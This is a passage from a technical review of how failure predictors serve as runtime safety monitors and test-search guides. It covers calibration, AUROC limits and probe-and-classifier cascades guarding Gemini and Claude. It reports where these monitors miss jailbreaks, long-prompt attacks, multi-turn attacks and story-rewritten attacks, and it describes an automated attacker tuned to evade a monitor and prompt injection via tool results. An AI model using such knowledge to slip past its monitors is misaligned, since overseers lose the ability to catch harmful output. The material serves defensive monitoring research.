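(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, and so n ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α)

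For α = 5% and δ = 5%, the bound is 58.4, so setting a threshold requires at least 59 safe cases. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether a monitor may have a threshold at all.

| Target false positive rate | Safe cases needed, guarantee on average | Safe cases needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
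| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 |

These minimums don't indicate how many failures the monitor will catch. With a larger set, developers can lower the threshold to the second or third highest safe score and still meet the target, which usually raises recall. The medicine assistant's monitor needed a false positive rate of 0.05% for most of its alarms to be real, so its developers would have to collect almost 6,000 answers known to be safe.

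The cases must also be independent, so repeated steps or runs of one task don't count separately. Gao tested a monitor for web-browsing agents on ST-WebAgentBench and measured an AUROC of 0.87 across task templates. But the calibration set contained only 23 independent safe task templates, and even a 10% target requires 29. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor's false positive rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm.

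Finally, the calibration cases must resemble the cases the monitor will be used on. Huang, Hu and colleagues aimed for false alarms on 10% of successful runs, using the guarantee that holds on average, and got between 7% and 13% on test runs from the same benchmarks, which is tolerable for many purposes. However, using a predictor to guide a search for failures deliberately makes the test cases unrepresentative. The safe cases from such a search would have unusually high scores, so calibrating on them would set the threshold too high for ordinary traffic. The monitor would raise few false alarms but miss more failures. Developers who use one predictor for both jobs should therefore set aside a random sample for calibration, or reweight the guided sample.

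### A high AUROC with no detections

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator would accept. Suppose every failure scores higher than 92% of safe cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, yet the monitor catches no failures at any threshold with a false positive rate below 8%. The same scores could still help testers. If 1 in 1,000 cases is a failure, the top-scoring tenth of cases contains all the failures, so testers who sampled at random from that tenth would find failures ten times as often as if they sampled from all cases. If they tested only the very highest scores, they would find none, because those cases are all safe.

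Gao found a gap of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in tool results. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. The monitors read the score once, just after the agent had received the planted instructions and before its next action, and predicted whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each case ten times and set the thresholds on separate calibration cases before looking at the test results.

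The main monitor was a probe on the activations at the last token. Gao compared it with a monitor that used only visible information, including forecasts from a larger language model, and with a combination of the two. Another probe averaged the activations over the whole request. A case counts as a false alarm if at least one safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as a detection if at least one unsafe attempt did. Of the 82 test cases, 75 included a safe attempt and 38 included an unsafe one, so 31 included both and count in both columns.

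| Monitor | False alarms, 5% target | Detections, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detections, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible information | 2 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Last-token probe | 0 of 75 | 2 of 38 | 14 of 75 | 20 of 38 |
| Combination | 0 of 75 | 1 of 38 | 15 of 75 | 22 of 38 |
| Averaged-activation probe | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |

The averaged-activation probe had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% target. This is partly because its AUROC was calculated over individual attempts, while detections were counted over whole cases. However, the last-token probe detected only two cases, even though its AUROC over cases was 0.80.

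At the 10% target, the other three monitors caught more than half of the unsafe cases, but their false alarm rates were 18.7% to 20.0%, about twice the target. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the last-token probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms. It is more likely that the test cases differed, since they involved different user tasks. Alarms also clustered by application. At the 5% target, both false alarms from the visible-information monitor involved the messaging tool Slack, giving a false alarm rate of 14% on safe Slack cases, compared with 2.7% on all safe cases.

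It is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary use. Most systems don't attempt a task ten times, and ten attempts give a safe case ten chances to set off an alarm. When Gao reanalysed only the first attempt at each case, the combined monitor at the 10% target raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe cases and caught 64% of unsafe ones. These rates look far better, but they come from only 34 safe cases and 14 unsafe ones, and detection at the same target ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts was used. The main test also had two fewer unsafe cases than the 40 Gao had required in advance, and it covered one kind of attack on one model. The test is good evidence that AUROC can't be used to certify an alarm, but weak evidence about how often alarms fail.

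Activations did help in two other settings. The first monitor judged whether a user's message described a high-stakes situation. Adding activations to simple word features raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% target, but the gain at the 10% target was small enough to be chance. The second monitor predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request. On requests that weren't in the training data, activations raised detection from 62% to 71% at the 5% target and from 74% to 77% at the 10% target. The monitors' AUROCs were about 0.96 and 0.94, but neither monitor reached the 80% detection that Gao had set as a minimum. High-stakes messages and refusals aren't failures in themselves, so these results show that activations can improve an alarm, but not that they predict failures.

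Developers can also train a predictor for the range of false positive rates at which it will operate. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao optimised the ranking only at false positive rates below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. When a version was tuned for the 5% target, detection was 57%, compared with 72% for the original, so the method isn't yet dependable.

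### What an alarm does to the outcome

An alarm can stop the output, pass the case to a stronger checker, call a person or tell the system to try again. These responses can also break runs that would have succeeded. Let p be the failure rate without the monitor, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

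p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested this condition on language-model agents. Their failure predictor was a small language model with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the monitor either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context.

On a question-answering benchmark, undoing actions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38% but made almost no difference for a second agent. A third agent answered 57% of questions correctly without a monitor, and at most 54% with one at any threshold between 0.4 and 0.9. With the predictor at its usual threshold, this agent scored 51%, and interrupting it at random just as often gave 49%. Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruptions themselves. In nearly all the ruined runs, the monitor had intervened during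 the first two steps, often when the agent already had the right answer.

Intervening did help on simulated household tasks, where the agent failed 89% of the time. In a 50-task pilot, intervening fixed about 12% of the runs that would have failed and broke about 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, intervening helps only if the failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. In the full test, the best intervention raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

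Better prediction would have helped only modestly. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have raised success on the question-answering benchmark by 4 to 8 points, while running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. These figures apply to two crude interventions. A monitor that blocks an irreversible action may be worth having even if it lowers the success rate.

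The medicine assistant shows why the success rate is too simple a measure. If the assistant's failure rate is 0.1% and a monitor corrects 90% of dangerous doses, the monitor still lowers the success rate if it spoils more than about 0.09% of good answers. This is because a needless referral to a pharmacist counts as much as an overdose in the success rate, though few people would consider them equally bad.

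Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, keep the two kinds of loss apart. They give each outcome a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures how much of its job the system gets done. They then define three averages over the cases that the system will meet:

- Safety gain = average of S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = average of S with a perfect model − S with the monitor
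- Availability cost = average of M without the monitor − M with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. The simplest scoring counts a missed failure as one unit of lost safety and a false alarm as one unit of lost mission value. Under this scoring, the residual hazard equals the undetected failure rate if every alarm on a real failure prevents the harm. For the medicine monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the safety gain is 0.0009, the residual hazard is 0.0001 and the availability cost is about 0.01.

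The same monitor can look very different when the scoring is more realistic. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians and added a monitor that stopped the car when the camera image lost contrast or the detected objects changed implausibly between frames. The monitor's checks were hand-written, but a learned monitor would be tested the same way. The monitor did well when scored frame by frame on detection errors, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. They then scored whole drives by whether the car hit the pedestrian and how long it kept moving. Without the monitor, about 15% of drives ended in an accident. The monitor prevented half of those accidents but cut the car's running time by 80%, because a single false alarm ended the drive.

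A false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. In Guerin and colleagues' simulation of emergency drone landings, the monitor sometimes rejected a good landing site when no other safe site was in view. Its safety gain averaged 0.805 when they scored every candidate site separately, but was 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone came down.

### Recognising a failure and predicting one

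An alarm's usefulness also depends on whether it comes before the harm. A monitor that recognises a tipped mug can stop a robot from making things worse, but it can't prevent the mug from tipping. The ReAP monitor has a separate predictor for each of these two tasks.

1. A detector reads the current camera images, compresses them into a short list of numbers and turns that list into a failure score. Liu and colleagues trained it on recorded runs labelled only as successes or failures. For failed runs the target score rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, because the early frames usually look normal.
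2. An action predictor takes the same images together with the movements that the robot is about to make. It estimates what the detector's list of numbers will be after those movements, and the detector's final layer turns that estimate into a score.

The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Liu and colleagues ran it on two robot-control models, OpenVLA and π0, in simulated household tasks. These are the counts from one training run, with each threshold aimed at a 15% false alarm rate:

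| Which part raised an alarm | OpenVLA, 75 failed runs | OpenVLA, 75 successful runs | π0, 60 failed runs | π0, 90 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Action predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

The action predictor alone caught some failures that still looked normal in the current image, such as a gripper about to turn too far, while the detector alone caught some that were already visible, such as a tipped object. Using both catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. If each flags at most a fraction α of successful runs, the pair can flag up to 2α. For OpenVLA, the pair flagged 28% of successful runs.

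The action predictor uses the planned movements. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with movements from another run of the same task, its balanced accuracy on OpenVLA fell from 0.76 to 0.67. It looks only one step ahead for OpenVLA and ten for π0, and looking 20 or 30 steps ahead gave slightly worse results. On average, the full monitor's first alarm preceded the start of the failures it caught by 8% of the run for OpenVLA and 4.5% for π0. These lead times are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

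The difference matters for sharing a predictor, because testers can't use a detector of visible failures to choose which cases to run. It can only detect a failure once a case is running. An action predictor could in principle rank planned movements before anyone tries them, although Liu and colleagues used theirs only for monitoring. In their trials on a real robot, they recorded the alarms but didn't let them change what the robot did, so the monitor's safety gain is still unknown.

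## Probes and classifiers that guard language models

Companies that serve language models to the public act on alarms from monitors. Google has added probes to public versions of Gemini, and Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers. These monitors screen for requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Both companies have published the monitors' design, compute use and error rates.

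### Training a probe

Training a probe leaves the guarded model unchanged and takes four steps:

1. Developers run labelled texts through the model and record the activations x_j at each token j.
2. The probe gives each token a raw score, z_j = w·x_j + b.
3. It combines the token scores into one score s for the text and converts that into a probability, p = σ(s).
4. An optimiser adjusts w and b to reduce the loss, −y·log p − (1 − y)·log(1 − p), where y is 1 for harmful text and 0 for harmless text.

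The loss is small when p is close to the label and grows without limit as p approaches the opposite label.

Developers also must choose which activations to read. Kramár and colleagues read a single layer halfway through Gemini, so they could store the activations on disk and reuse them to try many designs. Their main probes pass the activations through a small neural network before scoring them. About 3,200 labelled texts were enough to train these probes. Cunningham and colleagues read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 at once. About 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded against their probe, and more succeeded against versions that read fewer layers.

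Running a probe takes little computation because the guarded model has already produced the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

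### Combining the token scores

The simplest ways to combine the token scores are to average them or to take the highest:

mean: s = (1/n) Σ z_j

maximum: s = max(z_1, …, z_n)

Averaging token scores can hide a short harmful passage in a long answer. Suppose the medicine assistant writes an answer in which a dangerous dose takes up 20 tokens, and a probe for dangerous doses gives each of those tokens +5 and every other token −1. In a 100-token answer, the mean is (100 − 80)/100 = 0.2, which becomes a probability of 0.55. In a 1,000-token answer, the mean is (100 − 980)/1,000 = −0.88, or a probability of 0.29. A completely harmless answer would get 0.27, so the mean would barely distinguish them. The maximum token score is +5 in both dangerous answers.

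The maximum, however, lets a single stray token flag the whole text. Several designs therefore average over a short stretch and then take the highest average. One of them uses an exponential moving average, which updates at every token:

m_j = α·z_j + (1 − α)·m_(j−1)

With α = 0.5, one token scoring +5 among tokens scoring −1 raises the average to 2, while three in a row raise it to 4.25. With a threshold of 4, the monitor would flag the run of three but not the single token. The monitor has to store only one number between tokens, so Cunningham and colleagues use this average at runtime, although they train their probe with a sliding window of 16 tokens.

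### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many harmless prompts resemble these requests, such as a student's question about a famous breach or a request to check code for weaknesses. The researchers tested the probes under conditions missing from the training data, including jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

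| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing thresholds | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions and conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | No | No | Yes |
| Known and newly generated jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one column. Even the short ordinary prompts differed in topic, since those used to choose thresholds had nothing to do with coding and those in the test were all about it. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

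The linear probe that averages its scores across tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the average, did little better on long attacks. Using the highest token score instead of an average caught the attacks but flagged many harmless prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
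|---|---|---|
| Mean, linear probe | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum, linear probe | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, maximum at runtime | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues chose the design with 10-token windows for further tests. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

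Besides struggling with long inputs, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when simply asked whether each prompt was an attack, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe did better than Flash on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%.

The researchers scored each monitor with a single weighted error, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash and 6.2% for the averaging linear probe. The paper's text ranks one of the probes above every language model, but Flash comes first in its main results, and the uncertainty is too large to determine the order.

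The weights greatly affect the results. In an earlier version, a missed attack had a fifth of the weight. The selected design then flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%. If attacks were as rare as the medicine assistant's dangerous doses, most alarms would be false with either weighting.

### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

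A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a slower, more expensive model for the rest. The Gemini cascade has two thresholds, λ₁ and λ₂:

- If s ≤ λ₁, the prompt passes.
- If λ₁ < s < λ₂, a language model decides.
- If s ≥ λ₂, the monitor flags the prompt.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort a set of labelled prompts by probe score and start with the language model classifying all of them. They then reassign prompts to the probe from both ends of the list, always taking the step that adds the least error per language model call avoided. The probe classifies the lowest-scoring prompts as harmless and the highest-scoring ones as attacks, so the errors at the two ends add up.

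The cascade with Flash made the fewest weighted errors when it sent about 8% of cases to Flash in the paper's headline result, although an appendix gives about 3% for the same setting. Sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more often right about prompts with extreme scores. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them. The researchers report that a cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, though here too the error ranges overlap. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the deployed probes interrupt ordinary users.

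### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic began with separate classifiers for a language model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and restricted content. For example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes questions and answers to match the rules. Other steps translate them, paraphrase them or wrap them in known jailbreaks to make the training data more varied.

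The output classifier scores the answer token by token, and nobody can undo a stop, so the researchers wanted to train it on its highest score so far. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because each example then adjusts the score at only one token. They therefore started with the separate token scores and moved gradually to the maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

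Here ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The first prototype was robust but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers then added many more rules about harmless content, expanded the training data and reset the thresholds. The improved version covered the same range of weapons and refused about 1.7% of harmless traffic. A version limited to chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations, partly because it covered fewer subjects, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

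Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier and looked for ways to make it cheaper. They compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
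| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The systems guarded different Claude models, so the small differences in refusals mean little. The cascades also account for only part of the reduction in compute. By the time of the third system, newer classifier models and more efficient software had already cut the larger classifier's compute to a third. In that system, only about 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier, but the small one read all of it and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removed most of that compute and cut the total by a further factor of eight.

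The probe's training has to deal with labels that cover a whole exchange. A conversation may begin harmlessly and turn harmful later, yet its opening carries the label "harmful". If half the conversations with a given opening turn harmful, an ordinary loss teaches the probe to score that opening at about 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token t by

w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_k)

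where z̄_t is the average raw score over the latest 16 tokens and the sum runs over all scored positions k. Positions with low scores barely count, so the probe can give the opening a low score and wait for evidence. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight and a heavy penalty, which suits a monitor that can interrupt an answer at any token.

At runtime, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final raw score combines the two:

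z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the system flagged about 1 in every 110 of those exchanges. Combining the two scores helped because the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than a second text classifier's scores were. However, the classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe sends on, so it can't catch harmful ones that the probe misses. If the probe sent on 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 95% of those, the system's recall would be about 90%. The probe's threshold therefore has to be low, which is practical because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check.

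OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to watch for misbehaviour by its own models inside the company. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what these layers find.

### Locating harm within an agent's run

An agent may receive a harmful request, refuse it and go on to do useful work. A monitor that labels the whole run as harmful can't distinguish the refusal from the request. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. A language model divides each training conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. It then labels each passage by answering a set of policy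 questions, and leaves the passage unlabelled if the answers don't determine a label. The training set contains about a million labelled passages.

The probe reads one layer and keeps a running summary of 128 numbers, which it updates at every token. Unlike the moving average, it learns what to keep from earlier in the conversation. It has about 350,000 parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

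Alfano and colleagues set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless runs in a calibration set. On new runs, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.4% of harmless runs. Kimi K3, a large language model asked to judge one passage at a time, caught 72.7% of harmful passages with a similar false alarm rate. The gap was much smaller for whole runs, where the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi 92.6%. The probe had an advantage because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. When the limit on flagged harmless runs was 1% instead of 5%, the probe caught only 65% of harmful passages.

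Alarms did not always come in time. Of 2,828 harmful runs, 279 had their first alarm before the first harmful passage, 1,586 within it, and 795 after it. The other 168 runs had no alarm.

The probe's false alarm rate varied with the source of the run. With the 5% thresholds, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic runs and 6.9% of harmless runs from deployment data. It flagged 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users.

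Monitoring also slows the service more than the added arithmetic alone would, because each token must be scored before the user sees it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with Beam, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%.

Offline evaluation and runtime monitoring may call for different training labels. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one on passage labels and the other on a single label per run, and compared them on a version of AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 10%. In one pair, the passage-label probe scored 0.90 at locating harmful requests, against 0.64 for the run-label probe. The run-label probe was slightly better at ranking whole runs, at 0.96 against 0.95. Ranking runs is enough for testers choosing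 which stored runs to examine, but a monitor must locate the harmful request to interrupt at the right moment.

### Using the scores before release

All four groups used their scores offline, mainly to choose between versions of the monitor. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the data used to choose thresholds. They also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. Its best design did about as well as their own. Sharma and colleagues tested combinations of thresholds on a set of jailbreak attempts and kept the combination that caught the most attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers (people hired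 to attack the system) whose work was not in the training data.

Replaying recorded attacks can also measure how often harmful answers would get past both the model's own training and the monitor. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker on Beam and succeeded in 1,282 of 15,507 attempts, or 8.27%. When Alfano and colleagues replayed the successes, their probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 during it. The remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attempts, went undetected. The attacker had no feedback from the probe, so someone trying to evade it would probably succeed more often.

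Scores helped with labelling in two of the projects. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on a larger classifier's scores, although yes-or-no labels worked about as well. Alfano and colleagues manually reviewed passages that their probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless. Many of the passages from harmful runs did appear harmful, so their labels were probably wrong. The researchers left the labels and results unchanged.

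Only Kramár and colleagues report using a monitor's output to guide the search for new test cases. They had a language model write jailbreaks and, in early experiments, told it whether each attempt had evaded the monitor and produced a harmful answer. They then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised its success rate from 20% to 26%. In some early runs, the search found prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success.

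The search rewarded harmful cases that the monitor let through, which is nearly the reverse of using a search guide. Cunningham and colleagues used refusals in a more limited way, to decide whose red-teaming attempts to count. They included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to leave out those using the access for something else. Sharma and colleagues also generated attacks automatically, as did Alfano and colleagues, but neither group reports using its monitor's scores to choose them.

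None of the four papers reports ranking untested prompts by score and running the guarded model on the highest-scoring ones, so it is unknown whether these scores would help testers find the model's failures. Gemini may well refuse the requests that its probe scores highest. An exchange classifier could only rank stored answers for review. OpenAI does describe a tool, LASER, that combines logistic classifiers, which are as simple as linear probes, with reasoning models to find valuable data for safety evaluations. But it presents LASER only as an evaluation tool and doesn't mention using it as a runtime monitor.

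A monitor may also perform poorly if developers train it only on data from a search. When Alfano and colleagues trained their probe only on synthetic runs from automated attacks, it scored 0.94 on new synthetic runs but 0.70 on runs from deployment and outside suppliers, using the same restricted AUROC for passages. Training on a set of similar size that mixed all the sources lowered the first score only slightly, to 0.93, and raised the second to 0.84.

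## Predictors that have been used for both jobs

Developers can share a predictor between offline evaluation and runtime monitoring by keeping the trained predictor unchanged, retraining the same design, or training a new predictor on the same test results. Most published cases share a design or test results, and researchers have usually measured the predictor's performance on only one of the two jobs. Uesato and colleagues, for example, built a predictor to guide the search for failures but never ran it as a monitor. The clearest case of reuse went from monitoring to evaluation, starting with a monitor for self-driving cars.

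### SelfOracle as a monitor

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built SelfOracle to warn a self-driving car a few seconds before it leaves the road or hits something. Its main component is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The researchers trained it only on camera images from normal driving, so it should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. If an image has N pixel values x_i and the rebuilt image has values x′_i, the score is the reconstruction error

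e = (1/N) Σ (x_i − x′_i)²

SelfOracle's training data contain no failures, so it measures how unfamiliar a scene looks, which is only a stand-in for the chance of failure. It also gives the same image the same score regardless of which software is driving the car.

To set the threshold, Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. They then chose the threshold θ that a fraction ε of normal images should exceed:

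θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the fitted cumulative distribution. In their example the distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. For ε = 1%, θ is about 0.065. During driving, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few images before comparing them with θ, so that a single odd image doesn't set off an alarm.

The researchers tested SelfOracle on three driving networks in a simulator, over three tracks and eight sets of conditions. They added darkness, rain, snow and fog that were absent from the networks' training data. In their headline result, SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with false alarms in 1% of normal driving.

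The false alarm rate depended heavily on the weather. With one type of autoencoder and one driving network, a monitor set for a 5% false alarm rate raised false alarms in 4.2% of short stretches of normal driving but in 13.4% of safe stretches in unfamiliar conditions. In those unfamiliar conditions, it caught 149 of the 196 stretches that led to a failure and raised 304 false alarms, so about a third of its alarms were correct. That is much better than most monitors do on rare failures, but the researchers had made the weather bad enough for failures to be common.

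### SelfOracle as a search guide

Six years later, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues used SelfOracle to choose test cases (*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025). They wanted to find near misses, moments in an uneventful drive when a small change would have caused a collision. Simulating whole drives is slow, so rerunning only the seconds around these moments saves time.

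They started with 103 collision-free drives by a driving system called InterFuser and 111 by another called Transfuser, all in one simulated town. For each drive, a predictor picked up to four risky moments. The researchers cut out ten seconds around each moment and ran four altered versions, in which they replaced the nearest road user with a different model or changed its steering. They compared three ways to pick the moments:

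- Random choice, as a baseline.
- SelfOracle, which they used to rank stretches of road by their average reconstruction error.
- Foresee, their own forecaster, which works from the recorded positions, speeds and turning rates of the car and other road users.

Foresee's forecaster uses rules rather than a learned predictor. It finds vehicles that came within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians who came within 50 metres, and checks whether their paths crossed the car's. If not, it varies the car's speed and turning rate slightly and checks whether any of the new paths would pass within two metres of the other road user. It then ranks the moments by the type of encounter and by how close the road users came.

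The table gives the number of collisions that each method exposed, averaged over three repetitions.

| | Random | SelfOracle | Foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser: others cross in front of the car | 7.7 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| InterFuser: an obstacle appears after a turn | 14.3 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| InterFuser: other vehicles run a red light | 4.7 | 18.7 | 21.7 |
| InterFuser: the car must give way while turning | 6.0 | 2.7 | 19.7 |
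| InterFuser, all situations | 32.7 | 65.0 | 93.7 |
| Transfuser, all situations | 20.7 | 23.3 | 28.3 |
| Both systems | 53.3 | 88.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee exposed 38% more collisions than SelfOracle and 129% more than random choice. SelfOracle, the reused monitor, was still a useful guide, exposing 66% more collisions than random choice. Most of its advantage came from InterFuser, where it exposed 99% more, compared with 13% more on Transfuser.

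The gains were also uneven across situations. On InterFuser, SelfOracle did about as well as Foresee when an obstacle appeared after a turn, but worse than random choice when other road users crossed in front of the car. On Transfuser, by contrast, SelfOracle exposed 13.7 collisions in the crossing situation, compared with 5.7 for random choice, but only 9.7 in all other situations combined, compared with 15.0. The counts are small, and some of the variation must be due to chance. Still, testers who relied on SelfOracle alone would have found many collisions of one type but missed others that random testing exposes.

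An exhaustive search suggests that all three methods missed most of the collisions. Naziri and colleagues made alterations around each second of the InterFuser drives and found about 233 collisions with ten-second clips. Foresee found 40% as many, SelfOracle 28% and random choice 14%. The exhaustive search was much slower, though, finding 3.5 collisions an hour compared with Foresee's 14.6.

### Why the purpose-built guide did better

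One likely reason is that the two experiments involved different causes of failure. In 2019 the cars failed because of rain, snow, fog and darkness, which make an image look unfamiliar. The 2025 drives took place in standard conditions, and Naziri and colleagues trained SelfOracle on images from the same town. The danger came from the movement of other road users. A cyclist about to cross the car's path can look ordinary, and an unusual but harmless building can produce a large reconstruction error.

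Foresee also had better information. It used the exact positions of other vehicles, which a simulator records but a real car has to estimate from its sensors. It also examined each drive after it had ended, when the moment each road user came closest was already known, whereas a runtime monitor has to raise its alarm before that moment. Foresee's success in guiding a search is therefore weak evidence that it would make a good monitor, and SelfOracle's second place doesn't show that SelfOracle is a bad one.

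A simple rule can be competitive. Naziri and colleagues tested one that skipped most of the forecasting and took nearby road users in order of appearance. It exposed only 30 collisions on InterFuser. On Transfuser it exposed 34, more than Foresee's 28, but it needed 384 risky moments to do so, compared with 179 for Foresee. A developer who already has a monitor can try using it to guide testing with little extra work, but should compare it with simple rules like this one as well as with random choice.

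The comparison doesn't show how well one trained predictor does both jobs. Naziri and colleagues had to retrain SelfOracle for the new simulator and didn't report how accurate its alarms were there. The 77% detection rate and the 66% gain over random choice therefore come from different autoencoders, applied to different cars in different simulators.

### Predicting a robot's success rate

Robot researchers have also adapted a monitoring method for use before release. Anomaly detectors on robots usually run during operation and raise an alarm when the robot's surroundings look unlike its training data. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, used a detector of this kind to predict how well a robot arm would work in conditions that nobody had yet tried. Their system, RoboART, works as follows:

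1. An image generator edits ordinary camera images to show a new condition, such as blue lighting or a person standing near the table. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the most accurate or rejects all four.
2. The robot's control network turns each edited image into an embedding. The detector finds the most similar embeddings from ordinary training images and averages the distances to them. This average is the anomaly score.
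3. The detector flags every image with a score above a threshold τ. If it flags a fraction α of the images for a condition, the predicted success rate R is

R ≈ 1 − α

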